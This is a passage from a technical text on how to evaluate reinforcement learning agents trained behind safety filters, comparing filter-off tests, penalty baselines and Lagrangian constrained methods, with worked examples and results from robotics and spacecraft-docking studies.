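Many studies compare filtered and unfiltered agents by plotting reward or violations during training. Those plots gave the wrong ranking in the Snake experiment, where every shielded version of Agents 2 and 3 outperformed the unshielded version during training, but the order reversed when the researchers removed the shield. The filter-trained policy in Yang and colleagues' study also learned quickly and stayed safe during training, but did worse than the baseline when run without its filter.

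*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how persuasive such curves can be. It compares PPO without a shield to PPO with unsafe actions masked, averaging five runs of each on two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, earning 1 at the goal and losing 1 in the lava. The shielded agents soon reached high rewards with few violations, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. In the second, the agent must avoid a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly, while the unshielded one never learned an effective way to avoid capture.

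These curves support the paper's case for training with a shield and keeping it on afterward. They are not evidence that the shielded policy learned to avoid lava or adversaries, because the shield was on the whole time and the paper reports no test without it. The paper explains the adversary result by saying that the shield lets the agent concentrate on the task instead of discovering by trial and error how to avoid capture. An agent trained this way may be unable to avoid capture without the shield.

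A mask can hide a dangerous preference completely. Suppose that at the top of the stairs, the cart's network gives "fast ahead" a probability of 60%, and "left" and "stop" 20% each. The mask removes "fast ahead" and raises the other two to 50% each, so the training curve shows no falls. With the mask off, the cart drives at the stairs 60% of the time. Nothing in training directly pushed that figure down, because the cart never tried the action.

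Training curves also make the unfiltered agent look worse than its final policy. During training, an agent tries actions that it does not currently prefer, and near a hazard, some of these cause violations. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, started their grid-world agents with a 40% chance of taking a random action at each step. After every 1,000 training episodes, they ran 1,000 evaluation episodes with this chance set to zero, so random exploration did not affect the scores. But the shielded agents kept their shields during evaluation, so their scores still measure the policy and shield together.

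Cumulative counts also include early mistakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots the running total of violations for ordinary SAC and for a SAC policy combined with a filter. The combination had zero violations with the more rigorous of two filters, and its return was at least as high as the baselines'. This is good evidence that the filter works without sacrificing performance, but poor evidence about the policy alone, since a cart that fell 200 times early in training and never again would still finish with a total of 200.

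### Random and untrained policies as a floor

Even a proper filter-off comparison is easier to interpret with a third score, V(random, off), from a policy that picks its actions at random. This score measures how often violations happen without any learning, and it adds very little work because the random policy needs no training.

In the cliff example, a random policy falls in half of its episodes. The agent trained behind the filter with the naive rule also falls half the time, so it learned nothing about the cliff. The unfiltered agent never falls, but comparing the two agents without the random score would show only that filter training gave a worse result. The agent whose table started at 10 falls every time, which is worse than chance.

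The floor can also show that a test is too easy. A cart that steers at random may rarely leave the laundry room in its 400 steps, and so reach the stairs on only 2 trips in 100. If V(random, off) = 0.02, a filter-trained score of 0.05 is no evidence of caution, even though the filter-trained cart gets much farther and meets many more hazards.

An untrained copy of the agent's network provides a different lower baseline. A network with random initial weights may give nearly the same command in every state and send the cart in circles, so several initializations are better than one. In some tasks, a simple controller that heads straight for the goal is more informative than either. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots start on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so all the direct paths cross near the obstacles in the centre. A controller that ignored collisions would probably collide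 in most episodes, and its exact score would show whether 98.3% reflects a policy that learned to reach goals but learned nothing about collisions.

### Weak baselines and unexplained gains

Beating the unfiltered baseline means less if the baseline never learned the task. In Tappler and colleagues' grid worlds, the gap between shielded and unshielded agents depended on the difficulty of the task. In their zigzag worlds, pits line the direct route to the goal. Falling into one loses the agent 100 points and ends the episode, so an agent that keeps falling rarely finds the reward at the far end. Over 30 repetitions, agents with and without a shield performed almost identically in the three smallest worlds. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another set of worlds, where the pits lay farther from the best routes, the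 shield made hardly any difference at any size.

These scores include the shield's effect, but the same problem affects tests with the filter off. On a long, hazardous route, a filter can help by keeping the agent alive until it finds the goal. That gain is real, but an easier route, a more generous reward or longer training for the baseline might also have produced it. In one of the medium-sized zigzag worlds, the shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes and the unshielded ones took roughly twice as long, so a comparison at 10,000 episodes would have tested the baseline before it had learned to reach the goal.

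A weak baseline can make filter training look worse as well as better. A cart that never learned to leave the laundry room has V(none, off) = 0, so a competent filter-trained cart that falls a few times looks unsafe by comparison. Reporting S(none, off) reveals both problems. If the baseline rarely succeeds, the comparison mostly measures whether the filter helped the agent learn the task.

When the baseline is competent and the filter-trained agent is still safer, Δ does not explain why. The cart may have learned to brake, settled on the back corridor, or become a better driver through longer episodes. It is easy to credit the wrong part of training, as Guerrier and colleagues' third robot shows. Its filter's influence shrank during training until the robot's own actions went through unchanged. Tested without a filter, this robot reached the goal and avoided the obstacle, easily beating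 the unfiltered baseline. But early in training, its critic looked almost the same as that of the robot with a permanent filter, which drove through the obstacle. The third robot learned avoidance only later, as the filter's influence faded and the robot began to experience the obstacle for itself.

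## The same algorithm trained with a safety penalty

The simplest alternative to a filter is to deduct reward for unsafe behavior, and the unfiltered baseline does not include this penalty. An agent trained with a filter may be safer than that baseline but no safer than one trained with only the penalty. Many designers also combine the filter and the penalty, in which case the penalty may explain whatever the agent learned. Training the same algorithm with the penalty alone tests both possibilities.

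### Two kinds of penalty

A violation penalty deducts an amount w when the agent breaks the safety constraint:

r′ = r − w · 1[s′ is unsafe],

where r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some designs deduct more for worse violations. The linen cart loses w when it crosses the line at the top of the stairs, and nothing before that.

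A correction penalty deducts reward when the filter's action aᵠ differs from the requested action a. Its fixed and distance-based versions are

r′ = r − w · 1[aᵠ ≠ a] or r′ = r − w‖a − aᵠ‖².

Unlike a violation penalty, a correction penalty applies while the cart still has room to stop. But it also repeats the filter's mistakes, so if the filter blocks some safe actions, the penalty discourages them too.

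Agents trained behind a working filter usually receive a penalty when the filter corrects their actions, while agents trained without one usually receive a penalty when they violate a safety constraint. The two groups therefore differ in the kind of penalty as well as in whether they have a filter.

### Running the filter silently

The solution is to run the filter without letting it override the agent. At each training step, the filter calculates aᵠ and the learner deducts the correction penalty, but the machine still executes a. The penalty gives the agent the filter's information about which actions are dangerous. Comparing this agent with one trained with a violation penalty shows the effect of the early warning, and comparing it with one trained with a working filter and the same correction penalty shows the effect of the overrides.

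The match is imperfect because the same distance-based formula can deduct very different totals under the two conditions. Suppose the cart makes ten decisions per second, w is 1, and an early policy always requests 1 metre per second. With a silent filter, the cart covers the last 0.6 metres in six steps, loses about 4 points and falls, which ends the episode. With a working filter, the cart creeps toward the line without reaching it while the policy keeps requesting 1 metre per second, and if 300 steps remain, it loses about 289 points. A study should therefore report the total penalty under each condition as well as the weight.

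A silent filter must also produce an output in states that a working filter would never let the agent reach. A control barrier function still does so, because h is negative past the line and the filter therefore requires the cart to back away at some minimum speed. A backup controller that only brakes gives no useful output once the cart is halfway down the stairs, so the designers have to end the episode there or switch to a violation penalty. Since a silent filter prevents no accidents, this baseline is practical only in simulation or where accidents do little harm.

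### Four training conditions

Training with and without the filter, and with and without the penalty, gives four conditions: none, penalty, filter and filter+penalty. If the evaluator tests all four with the filter off, the filter's effect appears twice:

F₀ = V(filter, off) − V(none, off)

F₁ = V(filter+penalty, off) − V(penalty, off)

F₀ is the Δ from the comparison with the unfiltered baseline. F₁ is the effect of adding the filter's overrides to training that already includes the penalty. The average of F₀ and F₁ is the filter's main effect, and F₁ − F₀ is the interaction. The penalty's main effect is the average of V(penalty, off) − V(none, off) and V(filter+penalty, off) − V(filter, off).

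Main effects can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose the cart's violations per episode are 0.40 with no safety measure, 0.05 with the penalty, 0.60 with the filter and 0.05 with both. Then F₀ is +0.20 and F₁ is 0. The filter's main effect is +0.10, which matches neither F₀ nor F₁. The interaction is −0.20, which could be mistaken for evidence that the filter and the penalty work well together, although adding the filter to the penalty changed nothing. For an agent trained with both, F₁ measures the filter's contribution.

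An agent with an F₁ of zero may still have learned the constraint from the penalty and may brake reliably at the stairs. If F₁ is negative, the penalty alone cannot explain the extra safety, but a change in exploration still could, as with a negative Δ.

### The CBF-RL experiment

Yang and colleagues trained their point robot under all four conditions. The robot chooses a velocity v at each position q, and h(q) is its distance from the nearest obstacle or wall. Their filter accepts the velocity if

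∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q),

where the left side is the rate at which the distance changes. If the condition fails, the filter adds just enough velocity in the direction that increases the distance fastest:

v_safe = v + [(−αh(q) − ∇h(q) · v) / ‖∇h(q)‖²] ∇h(q).

For the linen cart, ∇h has length 1 and points away from the stairs. A request for 1 metre per second toward the stairs makes the left side −1, which is below the limit of −0.3, so the filter adds 0.7 metres per second backwards and the cart advances at 0.3. Using a formula avoids solving an optimization problem at every step, which saves a lot of computing when 4,096 simulated robots train in parallel. The condition is derived for continuous time, but the paper proves that the guarantee holds in a simulation with discrete steps, up to an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter.

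The safety reward uses the same quantities:

r_cbf = 100 · [min(∇h(q) · v + αh(q), 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / 0.5²) − 1].

Both parts are zero if the filter would accept the request and negative if it would change it. The cart's request for 1 metre per second would cost about 156 points, and a request for 0.4 about 14. (The formula also appears in print with max in place of min, which would pay the robot a bonus for keeping well clear of obstacles. The min version fits the paper's description of the term as a penalty for activating the filter.)

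The safety reward r_cbf contains v_safe, so the training code has to run the filter even for the robot trained with the safety reward alone. That robot is a silent-filter control, meaning that the filter computes v_safe but doesn't change the robot's actions. Its penalty formula is the same as that of the robot trained with both the safety reward and the filter. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments with the filter off.

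| | No safety reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter in training | 51.4% | 91.9% |
| Filter in training | 38.7% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded 41.3 percentage points more often than the one trained with neither. Nearly all of that gain came from the reward. Adding the filter lowered success by 12.7 points without the reward and raised it by 0.8 points with the reward. The interaction is therefore +13.5 points, almost entirely because the reward offset the drop that the filter caused on its own.

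The 0.8-point difference is 8 environments in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to +3.1 points, so we cannot tell from this test whether the overrides helped. The gap was wider when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. The robot trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time and the reward-only robot 87.6%. The interval for that 4.1-point gap runs from about 1.4 to 6.8 points, so luck in the test environments probably doesn't explain it.

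Luck in training is harder to rule out without a spread across seeds. If single runs typically vary by 3 points, two of them would often differ by 4 by chance. The result under disturbances is the study's best evidence that the overrides have an effect beyond the penalty's, and it would be worth repeating with ten seeds.

These scores are also success rates, and a robot can fail by timing out as well as by colliding. The reward-only robot failed in 8.1% of the undisturbed environments, and the robot trained with both failed in 7.3%. If the reward-only robot mostly timed out and the other mostly collided, the reward-only robot would be safer.

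The 41-point gain may also partly reflect the size of the penalty. The robot without a safety reward lost only 1 point for a collision, whereas the safety reward could deduct more than 100 points in one step. A collision penalty of 100 might have produced much of the same gain without any information from the filter, but the study did not test one.

### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 880 agents in 88 settings. They compared five training configurations.

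| Name in the paper | Does the filter act? | Penalty | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | Requested |
| Baseline punishment | No | Violation | Requested |
| RTA no punishment | Yes | None | Requested |
| RTA punishment | Yes | Correction | Requested |
| RTA corrected action | Yes | None | Executed |

The first four rows follow the four-condition design, except that the penalty-only agents receive a violation penalty instead of a silent correction penalty. The fifth row applies the safe-action recording rule.

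In the two-dimensional docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must get within 20 metres of it while moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Every step above the limit counts as a violation. The agent earns 0.0125 points per metre of approach and 1 point for docking, and loses 1 for crashing, drifting out of bounds or running out of time. The violation penalty is at least 0.1 points per step, and more if the spacecraft is far over the limit. The correction penalty is 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervenes.

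The main results below are for PPO with an "explicit simplex" filter, a replacement filter that switches to a backup controller when the requested action would take the spacecraft out of a predefined safe set. Each score is an average over ten agents, each tested for 100 episodes with the filter off.

| Training condition | Violations per episode | Steps per episode | Violations per 100 steps | Success rate |
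|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132.1 | 261 | 50.6 | 0.47 |
| Penalty | 1.14 | 759 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Filter | 154.9 | 230 | 67.3 | 0.83 |
| Filter+penalty | 1.25 | 703 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Filter, executed action stored | 18.1 | 18 | 99.9 | 0.00 |

Violations per episode can be misleading here because episode lengths differ so much. The agents in the last row were over the limit on practically every step, but they had a seventh as many violations per episode as the agents with no safety measure because their episodes lasted only 18 steps. The penalized agents are even safer than their counts suggest, because they flew for about three times as long as the agents without a penalty.

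Without a penalty, training behind the filter raised speeding from 50.6 to 67.3 violations per 100 steps. This fits the naive recording rule, under which requesting to go too fast doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The penalty cut the violation rate by a factor of more than 300, with or without the filter. The penalty-only and filter+penalty agents differed by about 0.1 violations per episode, with a margin of error of at least 0.2, so there is no sign that the filter made the penalized agents safer.

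How much the filter and the penalty interact depends on whether the filter's effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The filter added 16.7 violations per 100 steps without the penalty and 0.03 with it, which is a large interaction. But it multiplied the violation rate by 1.33 without the penalty and 1.18 with it, which is almost no interaction. Reporting all four scores lets readers calculate either measure.

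The success rates are more favorable to the filter, which raised them from 0.47 to 0.83 without the penalty and from 0.68 to 0.89 with it, so it may have taught the agents to dock. Hamilton and colleagues report separate scores for agents trained without a filter in each of their four filter experiments. These agents should perform the same whichever filter the experiment tests, so comparing their scores is a way to check how stable the results are.

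| Filter-off score, no filter in training | Explicit simplex | Explicit ASIF | Implicit simplex | Implicit ASIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no penalty | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Success, penalty | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Violations per episode, penalty | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The penalty-only success rate ranges from 0.68 to 0.93, even though each figure averages ten seeds. The filter's apparent gain of 0.21 for penalized agents is smaller than that 0.25 spread, so it could easily be noise. The violation counts vary little, so the finding about violations is much firmer than the one about success.

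### Other filters and algorithms

The four filters differ in two ways. A simplex filter switches to a backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) is a projection filter. An explicit filter uses a predefined safe set, while an implicit one simulates the backup controller to check whether that controller could still keep the system safe. The next table gives violations per episode with the filter off for PPO agents in the two-dimensional docking task and in a three-dimensional version.

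| Filter | 2D, penalty | 2D, filter+penalty | 3D, penalty | 3D, filter+penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Implicit simplex | 1.0 | 147.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Explicit ASIF | 1.2 | 152.8 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Implicit ASIF | 1.0 | 156.4 | 1.3 | 77.6 |

In all eight comparisons, agents trained with both a filter and the penalty committed at least as many violations as agents trained with the penalty alone. In four of them, they did far worse. With three of the filters in two dimensions, they broke the speed limit about as often per episode as agents with no safety measure.

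Hamilton and colleagues suggest that simplex filters are better for learning because they wait until the last moment to intervene, which lets the agent explore more freely and collect more varied data. The size of the correction penalty could also explain the difference. Each step lasts one second and each metre of approach earns 0.0125 points, so a correction offsets its 0.001 penalty if it leaves the spacecraft moving 0.08 metres per second faster than the agent would have flown by itself. A projection filter changes a request for too much speed as little as possible, so the spacecraft keeps moving at close to the highest speed the filter allows. Requesting too much speed and accepting the small penalty can therefore be a good strategy while the filter is on. With the filter off, the same requests break the limit, and the spacecraft would have to gain 8 metres per second to offset a violation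 penalty of 0.1.

The intervention counts fit this explanation. With the filter on, agents trained with the correction penalty and the explicit ASIF filter triggered it 199 times in an average episode of 512 steps, and they docked 93% of the time. Agents trained with the same penalty and the explicit simplex filter triggered theirs about once per episode. But Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so nobody has tested the explanation on this task. The eight comparisons also can't give a fair estimate of F₁, because that would require the same penalty for agents with and without a filter, and the penalty was at least 100 times smaller for those with one.

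In three dimensions, the implicit ASIF filter intervened on essentially every step of the filter-on tests, even for agents that had learned to fly safely without it. An agent that trains behind such a filter has almost no influence on the spacecraft's behavior, so it has little chance to learn from its own choices.

With SAC, the penalty reduced speeding, but the agents rarely docked. In two dimensions, penalty-only agents committed 10 to 18 violations per episode with the filter off, compared with 312 to 377 for agents with no safety measure. Every SAC configuration docked in fewer than 4% of filter-off episodes. Part of the paper's explanation is that the task's designers chose its reward values with PPO in mind. Adding a filter to the penalty made the SAC agents speed more, with 59 violations per episode for the explicit simplex filter and 283 to 341 for the others.

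The pendulum task had the opposite problem of being too easy. PPO agents trained without a filter or penalty kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps of every test episode. No safety measure could have improved on that, so a null result there can't be used to judge whether filters or penalties work.

### Removing the filter and the penalty together

Some studies test a combined method by removing the filter and the penalty together. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that choose both a control action and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer intervals reduce communication but leave more time for something to go wrong. If the filter predicts that the system will tilt too far or leave its allowed area by the end of the interval, it substitutes a backup controller's action and the shortest interval,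 and the agent loses 100 points.

In their ablation, they disabled both the override and the 100-point penalty. Over three seeds, the average interval fell on every system:

| System | Filter and penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The paper concludes that the filter is essential because the rest of the reward could not replace it. But the ablation also removed a very large penalty. On the pendulum, each override carries a 100-point penalty, while an agent can earn at most 10 points in one step. The published numbers don't show whether agents trained with only the penalty would also have reached 0.385 seconds, making the overrides unnecessary, or only 0.266, in which case the overrides accounted for the whole difference. Training with a silent filter, which would apply the same 100-point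 penalty without overriding any actions, would distinguish between these possibilities.

The test conditions differed as well, since the full method kept its filter on during evaluation. The filter intervened on 0.37% of steps on the pendulum, 0.04% on the cart-pole and 1.96% on the planar quadrotor, but a single intervention can prevent an episode from failing. A further experiment, on a three-dimensional quadrotor, avoids this problem because the policy trained with the full method never triggered its filter in the tests. Removing the filter and penalty from training hardly changed the average interval, which went from 0.302 to 0.310 seconds, but roughly doubled how far the quadrotor rolled from level. This shows that training with the filter and penalty affected the policy, though the result comes from a single seed and the cause could again be either the overrides or the penalty.

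The same paper includes agents with an automatically weighted penalty and no overrides, which come closer to the missing condition.

Yang and colleagues also did not report a humanoid policy trained with the safety reward alone. They trained a policy in simulation with both the filter and the safety reward, and a real robot running it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The robot climbed steps 0.3 metres high, on which the humanoid clipped its feet and stumbled under a policy trained with neither. This is good evidence for the combined method, but in the point-robot experiment the safety reward alone accounted for almost all of the gain.

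### Choosing the penalty's weight

A badly chosen weight makes the penalty baseline too easy to beat. In the earlier cart example, the route past the stairs had an average return of 0.805 with one fall in ten trips, and the back corridor had a return of 0.7 with no falls. A penalty of w per fall lowers the stairs route's average return to 0.805 − 0.1w. Unless the cart's driving improves, it will switch to the corridor only if w exceeds 1.05. Researchers who tried only w = 1 would wrongly conclude that penalties do not work.

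If the building has no back corridor, the cart's only other option is to stay in the laundry room and lose 0.4 points over 400 steps. Staying becomes the better choice once w exceeds 12.05. A study that tried only w = 20 would find a cart that never falls because it never leaves to deliver linen.

How long a penalty lasts matters as much as its size per step. Guerrier and colleagues found that the penalties their robot accumulated while inside the obstacle hindered learning. Applying a single penalty and then ending the episode is more common, and might have given a stronger baseline.

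A penalty weight that suits one algorithm may not suit another. When Haroon and colleagues trained PPO on the pendulum with the penalties they had used for other algorithms, it either settled on very short intervals or kept triggering the filter. They attribute this to how rarely the large deductions occurred, which were 100 points for an override and 1,000 for ending an episode with a violation. Off-policy algorithms can store these rare events and learn from them repeatedly, while PPO discards its data after each round of updates.

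Published studies have tested few safety weights. Yang and colleagues point out that reward shaping is often sensitive to the weights, but report results only for a weight of 100. Haroon and colleagues tried eleven weights for the communication part of their reward but kept the safety weight at 100.

A better procedure starts with penalty weights that span several orders of magnitude, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the largest reward the agent can earn in one step, with several seeds for each. Before looking at the results, the researchers choose a selection rule, such as the fewest filter-off violations among weights that keep success above 80%. They then train new agents with the chosen weight and test them on new episodes, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If four weights are equally good and their measured violation rates vary by chance with a standard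 deviation of 2 percentage points, the best one will look about 2 points better than it really is.

The filter+penalty agents need the same treatment. Comparing both kinds of agent at the same weight shows what the overrides add at that weight. Comparing each at its own best weight shows which method trains the safer policy, provided both had the same number of tuning attempts. Plotting violations against success for every weight allows both comparisons. If the filter+penalty agents have fewer violations at every level of success, the filter's advantage does not depend on a lucky choice of weight.

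The tuning scores must come from tests with the filter off, even for agents that train behind one. With the filter on, Hamilton and colleagues' explicit ASIF agents had a 93% success rate at a penalty of 0.001, so a researcher tuning on those scores would have had no reason to raise the penalty. With the filter off, the same agents broke the speed limit 153 times per episode.

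## Lagrangian and other constrained methods

A penalty baseline's performance depends on its penalty weight, which someone has to find by trial and error. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers instead set how many violations they will accept, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. The resulting policy is meant to be safe without a filter, so it is a natural comparison for a filter-trained agent. But it is a poor control, because it differs from that agent in far more than the filter.

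### The constrained problem

At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. With a cost of 1 per violation, J_C is the expected number of violations per episode. If episodes end at the first violation, it is the probability of having one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this problem as the standard way to formalize safe exploration.

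The Lagrangian method merges the two goals into one expression with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. While λ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary violation penalty of weight λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Each round of training has three steps:

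1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost, Ĵ_C.
2. Replace λ with max(λ + η(Ĵ_C − d), 0), where η is a step size.
3. Update the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost.

For example, the linen cart's route past the stairs has an average return of 0.805 and 0.10 falls per trip, while the back corridor has a return of 0.7 and no falls. Suppose d = 0.05, η = 2, and the policy switches completely to whichever route is better at the current λ.

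| Round | λ | Better route | Falls per trip | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stairs | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Stairs | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 1.0 | Stairs | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1.1 | Back corridor | 0 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 1.0 | Stairs | 0.10 | 1.1 |

From round 11 on, the cart alternates between the routes forever. The best solution is to take the stairs route on half of all trips, chosen at random, which gives exactly 0.05 falls and a return of 0.7525. The two routes score equally at λ = 1.05, but the updates keep overshooting it. Real policies change more gradually, though they can oscillate for the same reason.

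PPO-Lagrangian, the most common Lagrangian method, adds these steps to PPO. At each policy update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) approximates how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost, then looks for a change that raises the return while keeping the cost near or below the limit (Sauer, 2025, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Neither method is reliably stronger. OpenAI's researchers found that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO on *Safety Gym*, their benchmark suite of simulated robots, but Sauer found the opposite on several tasks from its successor, Safety Gymnasium. Studies should therefore run both methods if they have the resources.

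### A rival, not a control

V(Lagrangian, off) is the violation rate of the Lagrangian agent running alone. Comparing it with V(filter, off), along with the two success rates, shows which training method produces the better policy for an engineer who needs one that will run without a filter.

Comparing a filter-trained policy with a Lagrangian one shows little about whether the agent learned anything from the filter. Suppose the unfiltered baseline and the filter-trained cart each fall on 5 trips in 100, and a badly tuned Lagrangian cart falls on 20. The filter-trained cart is much safer than the Lagrangian cart, although the filter had no visible effect on the policy's safety. Now suppose the baseline falls on 40 trips, the filter-trained cart on 5 and the Lagrangian cart on 1. The filter-trained cart is less safe than the Lagrangian cart, although training with the filter cut falls by a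 factor of eight.

The comparison cannot isolate internalization because four things change together:

- **Objective.** The filter-trained cart maximizes task reward in a corridor where falls cannot happen. The Lagrangian cart maximizes task reward minus a price for falls.
- **Update rule.** PPO-Lagrangian adds estimates of future cost and a moving multiplier, and CPO replaces the policy update altogether. Sometimes the underlying algorithm differs as well. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares SAC behind a filter with CPO, so an off-policy method competes against an on-policy one.
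- **Information.** A filter often contains knowledge that a constrained agent has to discover. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a model of how actions lead to unsafe states, while its constrained rivals learn from costs.
- **Exploration.** The Lagrangian cart falls down the stairs during training and learns from it, and the filtered cart never does.

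A Lagrangian agent trained behind a working filter ends up as an ordinary filter-trained agent. The filter keeps the violation cost at zero, so with a positive limit d, each update lowers the multiplier λ by ηd, where η is the multiplier's learning rate, until λ reaches zero. The agent then trains as though it had no constraint.

A controlled version would base the constraint cost on corrections instead of violations. Two Lagrangian agents would each incur a cost of 1 whenever the filter changed, or would have changed, their action, but the filter would actually change only one agent's actions. This resembles the comparison between filter+penalty and penalty-only agents in the four-condition design. The two agents would probably still end up with different multipliers (λ), so part of any difference between them could come from the size of the penalty. Fixing λ at the same value for both would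 remove that problem, but it would also turn the method into a fixed penalty.

### Limits that permit violations

A filter tries to prevent every violation, while constrained methods usually permit some by setting a positive cost limit. The default limit in SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, is 25 per episode, according to SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*. Episodes in the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks last 1,000 steps, so if each unsafe step costs 1, an agent can be unsafe for 2.5% of an episode and still meet the limit. Where unsafe shortcuts earn more reward, the best policy under the constraint incurs all the cost the limit allows.

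A Lagrangian agent trained with a limit of 25 violations looks much less safe than a filtered agent with no violations. It also looks less safe than a filter-trained agent that averages 15 violations with the filter off, but its training gave it no incentive to go below 25. With a limit of 10, it might have had fewer violations than the filter-trained agent.

A limit on average cost also permits very bad individual episodes, an objection that *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* raises against the whole approach. In *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian agent learning to drive a simulated car to a goal had an average cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but the worst tenth of its episodes had costs of at least 51 and the worst hundredth at least 64. An agent with no constraint averaged 19.88, with corresponding figures of 52 and 68, so the constraint had changed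 little. Reporting only the averages would hide both agents' bad episodes.

The default limit of 25 can also switch the constraint off unnoticed. SafePO's documentation gives an initial multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an example with an episode cost of 50. The plain update above would raise λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. But if episodes end at the first violation, the cost can never exceed 1. The update then gives at most 0.001 + 0.035 × (1 − 25), which is negative, so λ becomes zero and stays there, making the supposed Lagrangian agent the same as the unfiltered baseline.

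### Choosing a fair limit

If d = 0, which seems to match the filter's target, the update can never lower λ because the average cost cannot be below zero. Every accident during exploration therefore permanently raises the penalty for violations, which can eventually make staying in the laundry room the cart's best option.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested several limits in a simulated city. The agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. An episode ends at the first violation. The table gives the return at the end of training, followed by the total number of violations during training, averaged over three runs on the larger map.

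| Cost limit d | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0.000 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | 0.602 / 773 | 0.094 / 339 | 0.000 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0.000 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |

At the smallest step size, the limit made almost no difference, probably because the multiplier rose too slowly. Larger steps reduced violations, but mostly by ruining the policy. The return of 0.405 is two-thirds of 0.607, so two of the three runs probably solved the task and the third failed completely. At the largest step size, no run earned any return unless the limit was 0.3. Even with d = 0, every setting had hundreds of violations, because the agent has to commit some before it can learn that they are penalized. These totals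 therefore measure safety during training, and a fair comparison of finished policies needs a separate test.

A better approach is to train constrained agents at several limits and measure each finished policy's violations and successes without a filter. Agents often miss their limits, so the comparison should use measured violations. Suppose the filter-trained cart falls on 5% of trips and succeeds on 90%. A Lagrangian cart with d = 0.05 falls on 8%, and one with d = 0.02 falls on 5% and succeeds on 93%. The filter-trained cart should be compared with the second Lagrangian cart, which has the same fall rate and a success rate 3 points higher. If agents can be trained at only one limit, V(filter, off) is a sensible choice for d, but V(filter, on) is unsuitable because it will usually be close to zero. If the hospital has set its own tolerance, d should equal that tolerance, and both carts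 have to meet it.

The training constraint also has to limit the same events that the test counts. For example, a limit on the number of episodes with a fall cannot be compared with a count of unsafe steps.

### Oscillation and failed baselines

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation in terms of control theory. The usual update is integral control, in which λ accumulates past differences between the cost and the limit. It keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit, by which time it may be much too high. To correct this, the paper adds terms that respond to the current cost and its rate of change.

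They report better performance and less sensitivity to settings, but later results are mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning, and no Lagrangian algorithm converged on its robot-arm task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such remedies only partly reduced the fluctuations and often lowered the final return.

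Oscillation makes the test result depend on when training stops. The cart in the example falls on 10% of trips if training ends while it prefers the stairs route, but never falls if training ends one round later. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which saved policies to test, and apply the same rule to every method. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) saved each policy at three late points in training, chose the safest on one set of episodes and tested it on another. Their multiplier-based baseline still varied widely across three seeds on a simple braking task.

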